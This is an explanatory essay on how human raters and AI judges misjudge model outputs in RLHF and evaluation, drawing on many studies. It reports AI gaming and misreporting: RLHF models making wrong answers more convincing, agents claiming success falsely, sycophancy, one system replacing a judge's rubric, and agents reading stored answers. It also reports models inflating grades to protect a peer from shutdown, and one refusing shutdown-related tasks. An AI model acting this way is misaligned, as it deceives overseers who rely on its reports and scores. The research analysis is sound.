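Careless raters do less damage than one might expect if they are careless at random. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe a rater who judges properly with probability θ and otherwise picks either answer by chance. If a careful rater would choose the sound answer with probability p, this rater does so with probability

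θp + (1 − θ)/2.

If p is 65% and θ is one half, the sound answer wins 57% of the time. The reward model still scores it higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.6 to about 0.3.

Real carelessness is probably more selective, because a hurried rater can still notice clumsy writing while skipping the check that would reveal a false claim. Suppose some raters check and see the flaw, as in the first row of the table, and the rest judge as in the last row. The sound answer then wins overall if just over a quarter of them check.

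### What raters earn and who checks their work

Companies disclose little about how they collect preference labels. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Developers often buy labels from specialist firms. A smaller contract costs about $500,000, and the labels arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. Teams expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality.

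Much of what is publicly known about raters' working conditions comes from raters who spoke to journalists. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, the contractor GlobalLogic paid American raters of Google's AI $16 to $21 an hour. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a newspaper interview with one of these raters, whose time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words. Some raters of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, had as little as three minutes, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

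Google replied that such ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models. If so, shared leniency could matter more, because it does not cancel out when people read a score on its own.

Advertised pay is now often higher. On 5 December 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026) listed typical rates of $35 to $150 an hour, with a median of $50. Many of these adverts are for specialists, and actual earnings may be lower. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which platform workers in the Global South were unpaid for about 34% of their working time.

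Raters have less reason than eBay buyers to be lenient. Someone who compares two answers has to mark one of them down, and there is no seller to retaliate. Some of the raters in the newspaper interviews feared reprisals, but for talking about their employer. The more likely problem is that criticism goes unrewarded, because raters are timed and paid by the hour.

Some raters also lack the necessary knowledge. In the past, GlobalLogic instructed reviewers to skip prompts that needed expertise they did not have, such as coding or mathematics, according to Android Authority. A skipped task shows that nobody qualified has judged the answer, but this is hidden when a reviewer guesses, because a guess looks the same as an informed label.

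Employers can try to catch careless raters with hidden check questions. Liu, Cai and their co-authors modelled a bonus for raters who do well on them. A rater who knows there is a pass mark will cut back on effort until their work is just good enough. Extra check questions therefore help less than they would if effort stayed the same. In the model, quadrupling the number of check questions reduces the variance of the test result by only a little more than half.

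They also tested two kinds of check question on 90 paid raters. One kind was an ordinary comparison with a clear answer, and the other contained an instruction, such as selecting the first option. The ordinary comparisons better separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones. The experiment compared kinds of question rather than levels of pay, so it does not show whether a bonus makes people look harder for flaws.

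Questions with clear answers can expose a rater who isn't reading, but they can't show whether an attentive rater overlooks hidden flaws. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that expert checks work poorly for preference labels because raters differ in what they prefer. They propose checking whether each rater's own labels are consistent instead, but this wouldn't catch a rater who misses the same flaw every time. By contrast, Gujarat's re-checks could catch auditors because the colleges measured the pollution directly.

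### Confident answers with factual errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested which kinds of error lower a text's overall quality score. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts, most of them from language models, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less.

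The raters may have cared less about facts than about getting an answer, or they may not have noticed the errors. A second experiment suggests that they missed many of them. Hosking and his co-authors had models answer either assertively or cautiously, and carefully annotated a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest in assertive answers. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

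This bias differs from one answer to the next, so it does not cancel out when two answers are compared. Training on such judgements would reward a confident tone as well as accuracy. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that this happens. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. But Llama 2 also differed from them in other ways, which might explain its tone.

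The raters were mostly paying attention. The researchers included some answers that belonged to a different prompt, and raters scored them below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But raters can spot a misplaced answer in seconds, while checking a fact can take minutes. The test rules out widespread random clicking, but not raters who read the answers without checking the facts. The researchers' count of errors suggests that more effort would have uncovered more of them, though the researchers may also have had more expertise than the raters and knew what they were looking for.

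The raters also made errors in the other direction. They marked answers as less factual when the answers appeared under the wrong prompt, although this does not change whether the facts are true. A bad general impression seems to have led them to report specific faults that were not there.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave their evaluators a reason to find errors. They hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer. These evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students judged computer programs, with ten minutes for each, and earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one.

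The evaluators judged a model's work from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar answers, and another with a reward model based on general preferences. For programming, the reward depended on passing two very simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on such tests.

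| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The share of correct answers hardly rose. The trained models supported their wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote.

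The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's answers as the others. They used the full three minutes for both sets of answers, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them. Since they also had money at stake, they probably could not find the errors in the time they had. Wen and colleagues did not vary the pay or the time limit, so their study does not show how many more errors the evaluators would have caught with more time.

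It is also unclear whether ordinary training would produce such convincing errors. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code. The reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could reward plausible arguments but not correct ones. The model in training was given only the beginning of each passage, which was too little to work out the answer in 86% to 88% of the examples. Training could therefore make the model more persuasive but hardly more accurate.

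Chandna and his co-authors repeated the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model, or another of their changes, must also have mattered. They did not repeat the other two versions or the tests with human evaluators. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which could also have distorted the result.

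According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators cannot read everything either. This fairly describes some oversight, though the original paper did not mention it. The table still shows that people accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models, but it is weak evidence that RLHF has this effect when the reward model is given the material it needs.

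### When raters see only part of the work

A reward model that is never given the passage is an extreme case of an overseer with a partial view, a problem that *When Your AIs Deceive You* studies mathematically. In the paper's analysis, the raters are honest, so any error comes from what they cannot see.

In one of its examples, an assistant is supposed to install a software package. By default, the log is empty both when the installation succeeds and when the assistant never tries. What the assistant learns in training depends on how the rater interprets an empty log. If the rater is 90% sure that it means success, the assistant learns to skip the installation. If the rater is only 10% sure, the assistant learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read, because it would otherwise get too little credit for good work.

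Write G for the true value of some behaviour and G_obs for its value as it appears to the rater. The overestimate is

max(0, G_obs − G),

and the underestimate is the same with G and G_obs swapped. The paper proves that if training on a partial view settles on behaviour that isn't truly the best, that behaviour must do at least one of two things. Either it increases the average overestimate, as when the assistant skips the work, or it gives up real value to reduce the underestimate, as with the long log. The proof assumes unlimited data and that the same events always look the same to the rater. A partial view therefore leads to optimism only if raters are too trusting about what they can't see.

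The researchers also tried correcting for silence by building the rater's beliefs into the reward model, which removed the assumption that the rater had seen everything. In simulations, training then produced the best behaviour in both versions of the installation example, and in three of four cases overall. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its error messages, because the rater's choices did not contain enough information to show that hiding them was bad. The correction also needs an accurate account of what raters believe, which would be hard for developers to get for real people.

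### Raters who contradict themselves

Some raters may have no settled opinion to withhold. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One person rated the same routine chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100, and gave a reworded version a score of 0.

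The inconsistent raters were also more permissive. In a dataset of harm ratings by 100 people, the less consistent half gave ratings averaging 13.19 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters raised the average rating and changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

The full set of ratings was not necessarily too lenient. Nobody knows the true harm of these prompts, so the consistent raters may have been too strict. The ratings also apply to users' requests, not the quality of a model's answers, although developers can use such ratings to decide which requests a model should refuse.

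The scale may explain part of the pattern. Suppose a request deserves a harm score of 90, but half of a rater's scores are random, with an average of 50. The overall average will be 70, so random scores make a very harmful request seem milder, and they would also make a harmless request seem worse. If raters compared two answers instead, random choices would only bring the result closer to a tie.

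Ghafouri and his co-authors doubt that inattention fully explains the contradictions, because raters who had passed attention checks also contradicted themselves. They classified 44 cases in which a rater had given identical content very different scores, and judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them. More pay might make such raters more careful without giving them a preference. Ghafouri and his co-authors have not tested whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

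*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that distressing working conditions could also change which answers raters prefer. If the same conditions affected many raters in the same way, collecting more labels would not remove the bias. The paper offers a plan for testing this hypothesis but no results. It notes that most public evidence of strain is about people who label harmful content, and that there is less about people who compare answers.

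### The April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. A week later, the company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

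The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that users' feedback had probably amplified the problem because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' clicks score them 0.2 and 1.0. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and clicks have 30%, the honest answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.58. If the weights are equal, the scores are 0.60 and 0.70, so training favours the flattering answer even though no rater has changed their mind.

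Many users who clicked thumbs-up may have liked the answer rather than held back criticism, and they could not have known whether the advice would serve them well a month later. If so, paying them more or protecting them from the consequences of criticizing would not have improved the signal. Because rating was voluntary, some users clicked neither button, and OpenAI's account does not say how many.

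Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests. A small number of users then tried it in a live comparison with the existing model and seemed to like it. But the comparison's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the kind of signal OpenAI had just added to the training, so it was not an independent check on whether that signal was misleading.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy in this round of hands-on testing, although the company had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' impressions against good results from the tests and the users, and decided to release the model.

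OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers spoke up, and the people in charge considered what they said. OpenAI's account does not suggest that anyone punished them or discouraged them from objecting. Their situation differs from that of the eBay buyers who said nothing for fear of a bad rating in return. Better protection for the testers would have changed little, because the problem was how much weight the people in charge gave their criticism. Inability also played a part, since the testers noticed a change but did not identify it as sycophancy, and no measurement supported their impression.

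OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision, but whether it was unreasonable at the time depends on how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, but did not say in its account how testers had reacted to the others. Their doubts about this one would have been weak evidence if they had objected to every update, and much stronger evidence if they had never objected before.

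OpenAI then promised to change its rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, could stop a release. The company committed to acting on testers' impressions even when the numbers looked good. It also planned tests for sycophancy and an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback. These rules give a few critics more power over a release. They will probably also cause more false alarms, since a vague feeling that something is off can now delay a harmless update.

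### Whether preference labels drift

Wen and colleagues come closest to showing drift, because they measured both approval and correctness before and after training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness hardly changed, so the gap between them grew. But they measured only twice, and the faults that Chandna and colleagues found probably inflated the growth. Hosking and colleagues studied a single period. OpenAI's account concerns one update and gives no series of ratings.

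Developers can measure drift when they collect new labels on answers from their latest models, which they often do. Lambert mentions that Meta gathered data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. New labels can correct faults that raters can see, such as a sudden increase in flattery, but not faults that stay hidden. A developer could plant known errors in some answers at every stage and count how many the raters catch. If raters caught 60% in the first stage and 40% in the last, with the same kind of errors and the same time limit, the labels would have become more optimistic as the answers became more polished.

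## AI judges that pass bad work

Developers replace human raters with AI judges to save time and money. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) mentions that such judges also moderate content, decide whether a draft needs another revision and settle disagreements between AI agents. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) needed about 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 recordings of AI agents using computers. The most accurate AI judge they tested evaluated the same recordings for about $100.

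An AI judge may pass bad work because it can't find the fault, or because its training or instructions made it lenient. It has no client to lose and gets no fee for a hasty verdict.

### Feedback on student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, 14 language models each wrote feedback on 366 faulty student programs, then marked all 14 models' feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found that between 86.5% and 95.4% of it was valid. Most of the AI judges passed nearly all the valid feedback but caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback.

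A few judges were much stricter. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. For one author whose feedback was 92.8% valid, the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The largest error was therefore an underestimate, although most judges were too optimistic.

A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Voting removes errors that judges make independently, but these judges tended to overlook the same items. All 14 missed about 26% of the invalid items, compared with the roughly 4% expected if each had independently caught a fifth of them.

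Missing verdicts also made voting less reliable. The judges gave no usable verdict in 9.7% of cases, and under a rule that required eight votes for "valid", each missing vote had the same effect as an objection. The majority's estimate of an author's quality was wrong by up to 14.8 percentage points, or 4.8 points after the researchers repaired most of the gaps.

The researchers then tried a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges object. It reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, but it still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, and it wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. About 7.5% of all the feedback was invalid, so in 1,000 items there would be roughly

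- 75 × 0.691 ≈ 52 misses
- 925 × 0.045 ≈ 42 false alarms.

These errors nearly cancel out, so the pass rate is only about 1 point too high. But students would still receive 52 of the 75 bad items. If 30% of the feedback were invalid, the same error rates would make the pass rate about 18 points too high. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

### Correcting the estimate with human labels

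*Beyond Consensus* could correct the estimate more accurately with a small human-labelled set, by applying the earlier formula for the pass rate to every pair of author and judge. The 14 authors and 14 judges give 196 pass rates, which are used to estimate 42 unknowns: the share of each author's feedback that is valid, and each judge's miss and false-alarm rates. Without human labels the method works badly, with a largest error of 15.8 points, because a high pass rate can come from good feedback or from a lenient judge. Human labels for one author's feedback made it about as accurate as the veto. Labels for five authors reduced the largest error to 1.2 points, although this figure rests on predictions for only six authors. The labelling took about 40 hours per author.

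*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a simpler version for a single judge. People label a small sample, and the developer measures the judge's error rates on that sample and uses them to correct the overall pass rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that such corrections are fragile when the judge is poor. The correction divides by 1 minus the sum of the judge's miss and false-alarm rates. For a judge that misses 75% of flaws and raises false alarms on 4% of sound work, the divisor is 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes an error of almost five points in the corrected rate.

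Using the same error rates for different models can also introduce bias. Suppose that two models both do sound work 80% of the time, but the second one's flaws are harder to spot:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound work | 80% | 80% |
| Flaws the judge misses | 75% | 85% |
| Judge's pass rate | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| Pass rate corrected with the first model's error rates | 80% | 89.5% |

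The correction turns a false gap of 2 points into one of almost 10. If the second model is the successor to the first, a developer who doesn't label any of the new model's work will report a large improvement that never happened.

### Agents that report their own success

The agents in Sun and colleagues' recordings carried out tasks on websites, phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers. Three people checked each recording independently, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements. The agents had failed in 57% of the recordings. Each of 27 AI judges then saw the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed the task.

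The judges wrongly accepted failures about three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes. Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task. The mix of recordings explains a little of this, since a judge with the same error rate on failures and successes would still make about 1.3 wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection.

These are the results for five of the judges. The last column covers 284 especially hard recordings, most of which had divided the human annotators:

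| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Failures caught, hard recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 64.6% |

The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was only slightly lenient on the full set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was too strict. Leniency was worst among weaker models, which are also the cheapest to use for the millions of verdicts that training may require.

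To find out what the judges relied on, Sun and colleagues changed or removed parts of the record. Changing which screenshots the judges saw altered 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than changed when the same judge was asked twice. Removing the agent's reasoning and list of actions altered 22.7% of verdicts and reduced accuracy by 7.2 points. The researchers conclude that judges rely mainly on the agent's own account, and so accept failed runs that end with a confident claim of success.

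This is plausible, but the text also contains useful evidence, which is why accuracy fell without it. Removing only the agent's stated reasoning reduced accuracy by just 1.8 points, so the actions mattered more. The test shows that judges depend on the text, but does not measure how much of their leniency comes from the agent's claims.

Voting helped little here too. A majority vote of the top three judges was about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, although for 99% of the recordings at least one judge in the pool was right. At least one judge objected to nearly every bad run, but there was no way to tell from the vote count which objections to trust. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, similarly found that asking one judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated.

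Training can remove much of the leniency. Sun and colleagues trained two small judges on about 100,000 examples, using only recordings that several strong judges agreed on. The larger judge accepted 85.0% of successes and rejected 86.2% of failures, at a small fraction of the cost of the best judges.

### Telling a judge what a low score will lead to

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges become more lenient when criticism has consequences in *Context Over Content*. Three open-weight models (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1) marked the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, making 18,240 judgements in all. The answers included refusals and harmless, subtly harmful and openly harmful responses.

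One set of instructions gave the judge no context. Each of the others told the judge either that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. All three messages made judges more lenient on average. The researchers had expected the release message to make them stricter, because passing a dangerous model would then do more harm.

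The largest shift on the two safety benchmarks was in how often DeepSeek-R1 flagged subtly harmful answers to requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests:

| What the judge was told | Answers flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Nothing about consequences | 33.1% |
| Low scores lead to retraining | 26.0% |
| Low scores lead to shutdown | 30.8% |
| High scores lead to release | 23.3% |

The paper's discussion links the 23.3% to the threat of shutdown, but its results show that it came from the promise of release.

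The average effect was small. The paper reports about 3 points, but its detailed results for the two safety benchmarks average about 1.6 points (2.7 on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard). Of the 72 comparisons in those results, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 did not change. Some of the leniency made the judges more accurate, because on HarmBench they also wrongly flagged fewer harmless answers.

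Gupta and colleagues suggest that these models learned in training to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. But the three messages also mentioned an evaluation, which the neutral instructions did not. A fourth message that mentioned an evaluation without any consequences would have shown whether the consequences mattered. The threat of shutdown had less effect than the threat of retraining (1.3 points against 2.2), which is hard to explain if the judges were reluctant to do harm.

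DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers searched 4,560 of its reasoning texts for words such as "retrain", "shut down" and "consequence", and found no matches. They conclude that people could not detect the bias by reading the judge's reasoning. But a word search can miss a paraphrase. The list also included ordinary words such as "production" and "permanently", which would probably appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so the search may not have worked as intended.

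This experiment is the closest test of how AI judges behave when criticism has harmful consequences, although the harm would fall on the model being judged. The judge is like an employer who hesitates to damage a freelancer's career, rather than an eBay buyer who fears retaliation. The experiment also tested only open-weight judges, so it does not show how the leading proprietary models would react.

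*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested proprietary models in a different setting. Its eight models worked as agents at a fictional company, and some of their tasks involved grading another AI agent that would be shut down if it scored too low. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that some models inflated failing scores to keep the other agent above the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, but its written reasoning mentioned the threshold, so reading it would have exposed the bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to carry out tasks that would lead to a shutdown.

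A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and found effects in the same direction in most scenarios, though the effect sizes sometimes differed greatly. It also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and found no significant difference in how much the models protected the human and the AI. Loyalty to other AI systems therefore does not seem to explain any reluctance to criticise. The models may also have been reproducing a familiar story about a colleague in danger, since the scenarios described how well the model and its colleague had worked together.

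### Judges that reject good work

AI judges can also be much too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models had to decide whether each program met the requirements without running it. The researchers asked for a yes or no, for a verdict with an explanation, or for a verdict followed by an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. GPT-4o gave these results on two of the three sets of tasks:

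| Request | Correct programs rejected, HumanEval | Correct programs rejected, MBPP | Faulty programs accepted, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26.2% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
| With an explanation | 58.5% | 74.1% | 0% |
| With an explanation and a fix | 73.2% | 87.9% | 0% |

On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty programs when asked for a yes or no. When asked for an explanation and a fix, it accepted almost none of them, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. A developer who acted on every objection would spend much of their time repairing code that already worked.

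Almost half of the wrong rejections were based on a supposed flaw in the program's logic, and another 14% on a requirement that was not in the task. Asking for a fix may have implied that something needed fixing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected more correct programs when asked for a fix, but its error rates changed less than GPT-4o's. Mistral Small became more lenient on HumanEval when asked to explain its verdict, so asking for an explanation does not always make a judge stricter.

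AI judges were also strict when marking essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI judges marked 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and eleven marked more harshly than the human reference. On average, the most generous judge gave 30 points more than the reference and the harshest gave 189 points less. Yet all 12 judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether a judge puts essays in roughly the right order, so it does not show whether the marks are too low overall.

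The human marks came from essay-correction websites and may themselves have been generous. But the 219-point gap between the harshest and most generous judges does not depend on those marks. On four sets of English essays, the gap between AI judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1% on average.

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that four of five AI judges gave higher scores than human experts. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), one of five judges gave higher average scores than the others on every measure, but without human scores for comparison, this shows only that the judges disagreed.

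In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) asked three AI judges to score chatbots' replies in simulated mental-health conversations, where leniency could be dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8% of the replies to people in crisis as failures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash marked only 9.7%. Gemini also scored replies from its own model family about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than the other judges did. Averaging the three judges' scores would leave part of this leniency in the result.

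A psychologist's ratings suggested that Gemini was too lenient, but they came from only one person, who had helped design the test and worked for a company developing its own judge.

### What sets the direction of error

GPT-4o missed 31% of the failed computer tasks in OSReward, but only 2.4% of the faulty programs in HumanEval when asked for a yes or no. A model's general tendency to be lenient or strict therefore cannot explain these results.

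One likely reason is that the two kinds of work came with different evidence. The computer-use agents described what they had done and often claimed success, and a judge that could not verify the claim could accept it. The programs came with no such claim, and a judge that could not run them could always imagine a case in which they would fail. The studies also differed in their instructions and in the kinds of flaws involved, so this comparison does not prove the explanation.

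The evidence that the wording of the request matters is better, because Jin and Chen changed the wording while keeping the programs the same. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) likewise aims to reduce wrongly granted passes by changing only the written marking criteria. In Keeman and Keeman's study, judges disagreed widely about the quality of replies but mostly agreed about whether the user was in crisis, where they tended to raise too many alarms. Judges may be more cautious when asked whether a person needs to step in.

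A developer can test for these effects by giving the judge work of known quality, with and without a claim of success, and asking about the work in different ways. If removing the claim makes the judge catch more failures without rejecting more successes, the claim was misleading it. If the judge rejects more of everything, it has become stricter but no better at telling good work from bad.

### When the judge changes or the work adapts to it

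Sunkavalli compared older and newer versions of several judges on the same essays and found that every update changed how strictly they marked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while a newer version of Amazon's Nova Lite scored them 125 points higher than the old one. A school that switched judges between two years could report a large rise or fall in writing ability even if the essays were equally good. This drift can go in either direction and is unrelated to any growing fear of criticizing.

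Regular checks can catch most of these changes. When Sunkavalli had both versions mark the same 20 essays, the comparison usually detected four of the five shifts. The smallest, 19 points, took about 100 essays to detect. Recalibrating each version against 100 human-marked essays removed the false 133-point fall on average, though the judges still disagreed with people about individual essays.

AI systems can also adapt their work to a judge that stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one AI model repeatedly rewrites instructions to get a better score. In one case, the model replaced a judge's entire marking guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable scores, so the software gave everything a default score of 3 out of 5. This happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's own scores had been, so the system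 kept the change as an improvement. In another, agents got a 100% pass rate by reading stored answers, when their true success rate was 68%.

These are one engineer's observations from mostly small tests, and some of the failures were in the surrounding software, but they are concrete cases of a system adapting to its score.

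## AI critics trained to avoid false alarms

An AI critic's complaint is easier to check than an AI judge's bare verdict, because it names a specific fault. Developers who train a critic have to decide how much to reward it for finding real faults and how much to penalise it for reporting false ones. If they penalise false alarms heavily, the critic learns to leave out faults that it considers likely but not certain.

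### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, an early OpenAI critic based on GPT-4. To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

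The contractors then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by AI models and one based on their own description of the bug. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed a serious problem, made trivial complaints or invented a problem, and how good it was overall. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings and used its scores to train CriticGPT. Contractors had instructions to favour accurate and concise critiques, so inventing a bug could lower the critic's reward.

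For comparison, contractors from the same group reviewed the code themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the paper shows the catch rates only in a chart. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones in 63% of comparisons.

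McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. Some also didn't know particular software libraries, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. Part of the gap may therefore come from effort rather than ability, but the study did not test whether higher pay would have led to longer reviews.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reread the answer alongside the critique, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. This comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and a convincing critique may have swayed some raters. Even so, the critic found hundreds of errors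 that the first raters had missed.

Critics that made more claims caught more bugs but also invented more. On naturally occurring bugs, training made CriticGPT more cautious than ChatGPT. It invented fewer problems, but its critiques could also be less complete, partly because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The researchers could make it less cautious by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

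reward score + L × number of passages criticised.

Suppose a critique of two passages has a reward score of 1.0 and a critique of five passages scores 0.4. If L, which is added for each passage, is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, and the short critique wins. If L is 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, and the long one wins. At the settings the researchers tried, CriticGPT criticised between two and five passages on average. The researchers mostly used four, but did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

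Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. But on hard problems from programming contests, an AI critic barely helped people choose the correct solution from two. Making the critic more willing to object would probably not have helped, because it could not find the faults.

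### When a comment is worth making

Maja Trębacz, who worked on CriticGPT, later helped OpenAI build a code reviewer for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that it can search a whole codebase and run code, which helps it catch more bugs and raise fewer false alarms. They deliberately let it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. They want it to make comments for which this sum is as large as possible:

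P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

A comment is worth making if the sum is above zero. Write p for the reviewer's confidence that the bug is real, S for the cost saved, V for the cost of checking and F for the cost of a false alarm. The reviewer should then comment if

p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Trębacz and colleagues give no values for these costs. Here are some invented ones:

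| Cost saved | Cost of checking | Cost of a false alarm | Comment if confidence is above |
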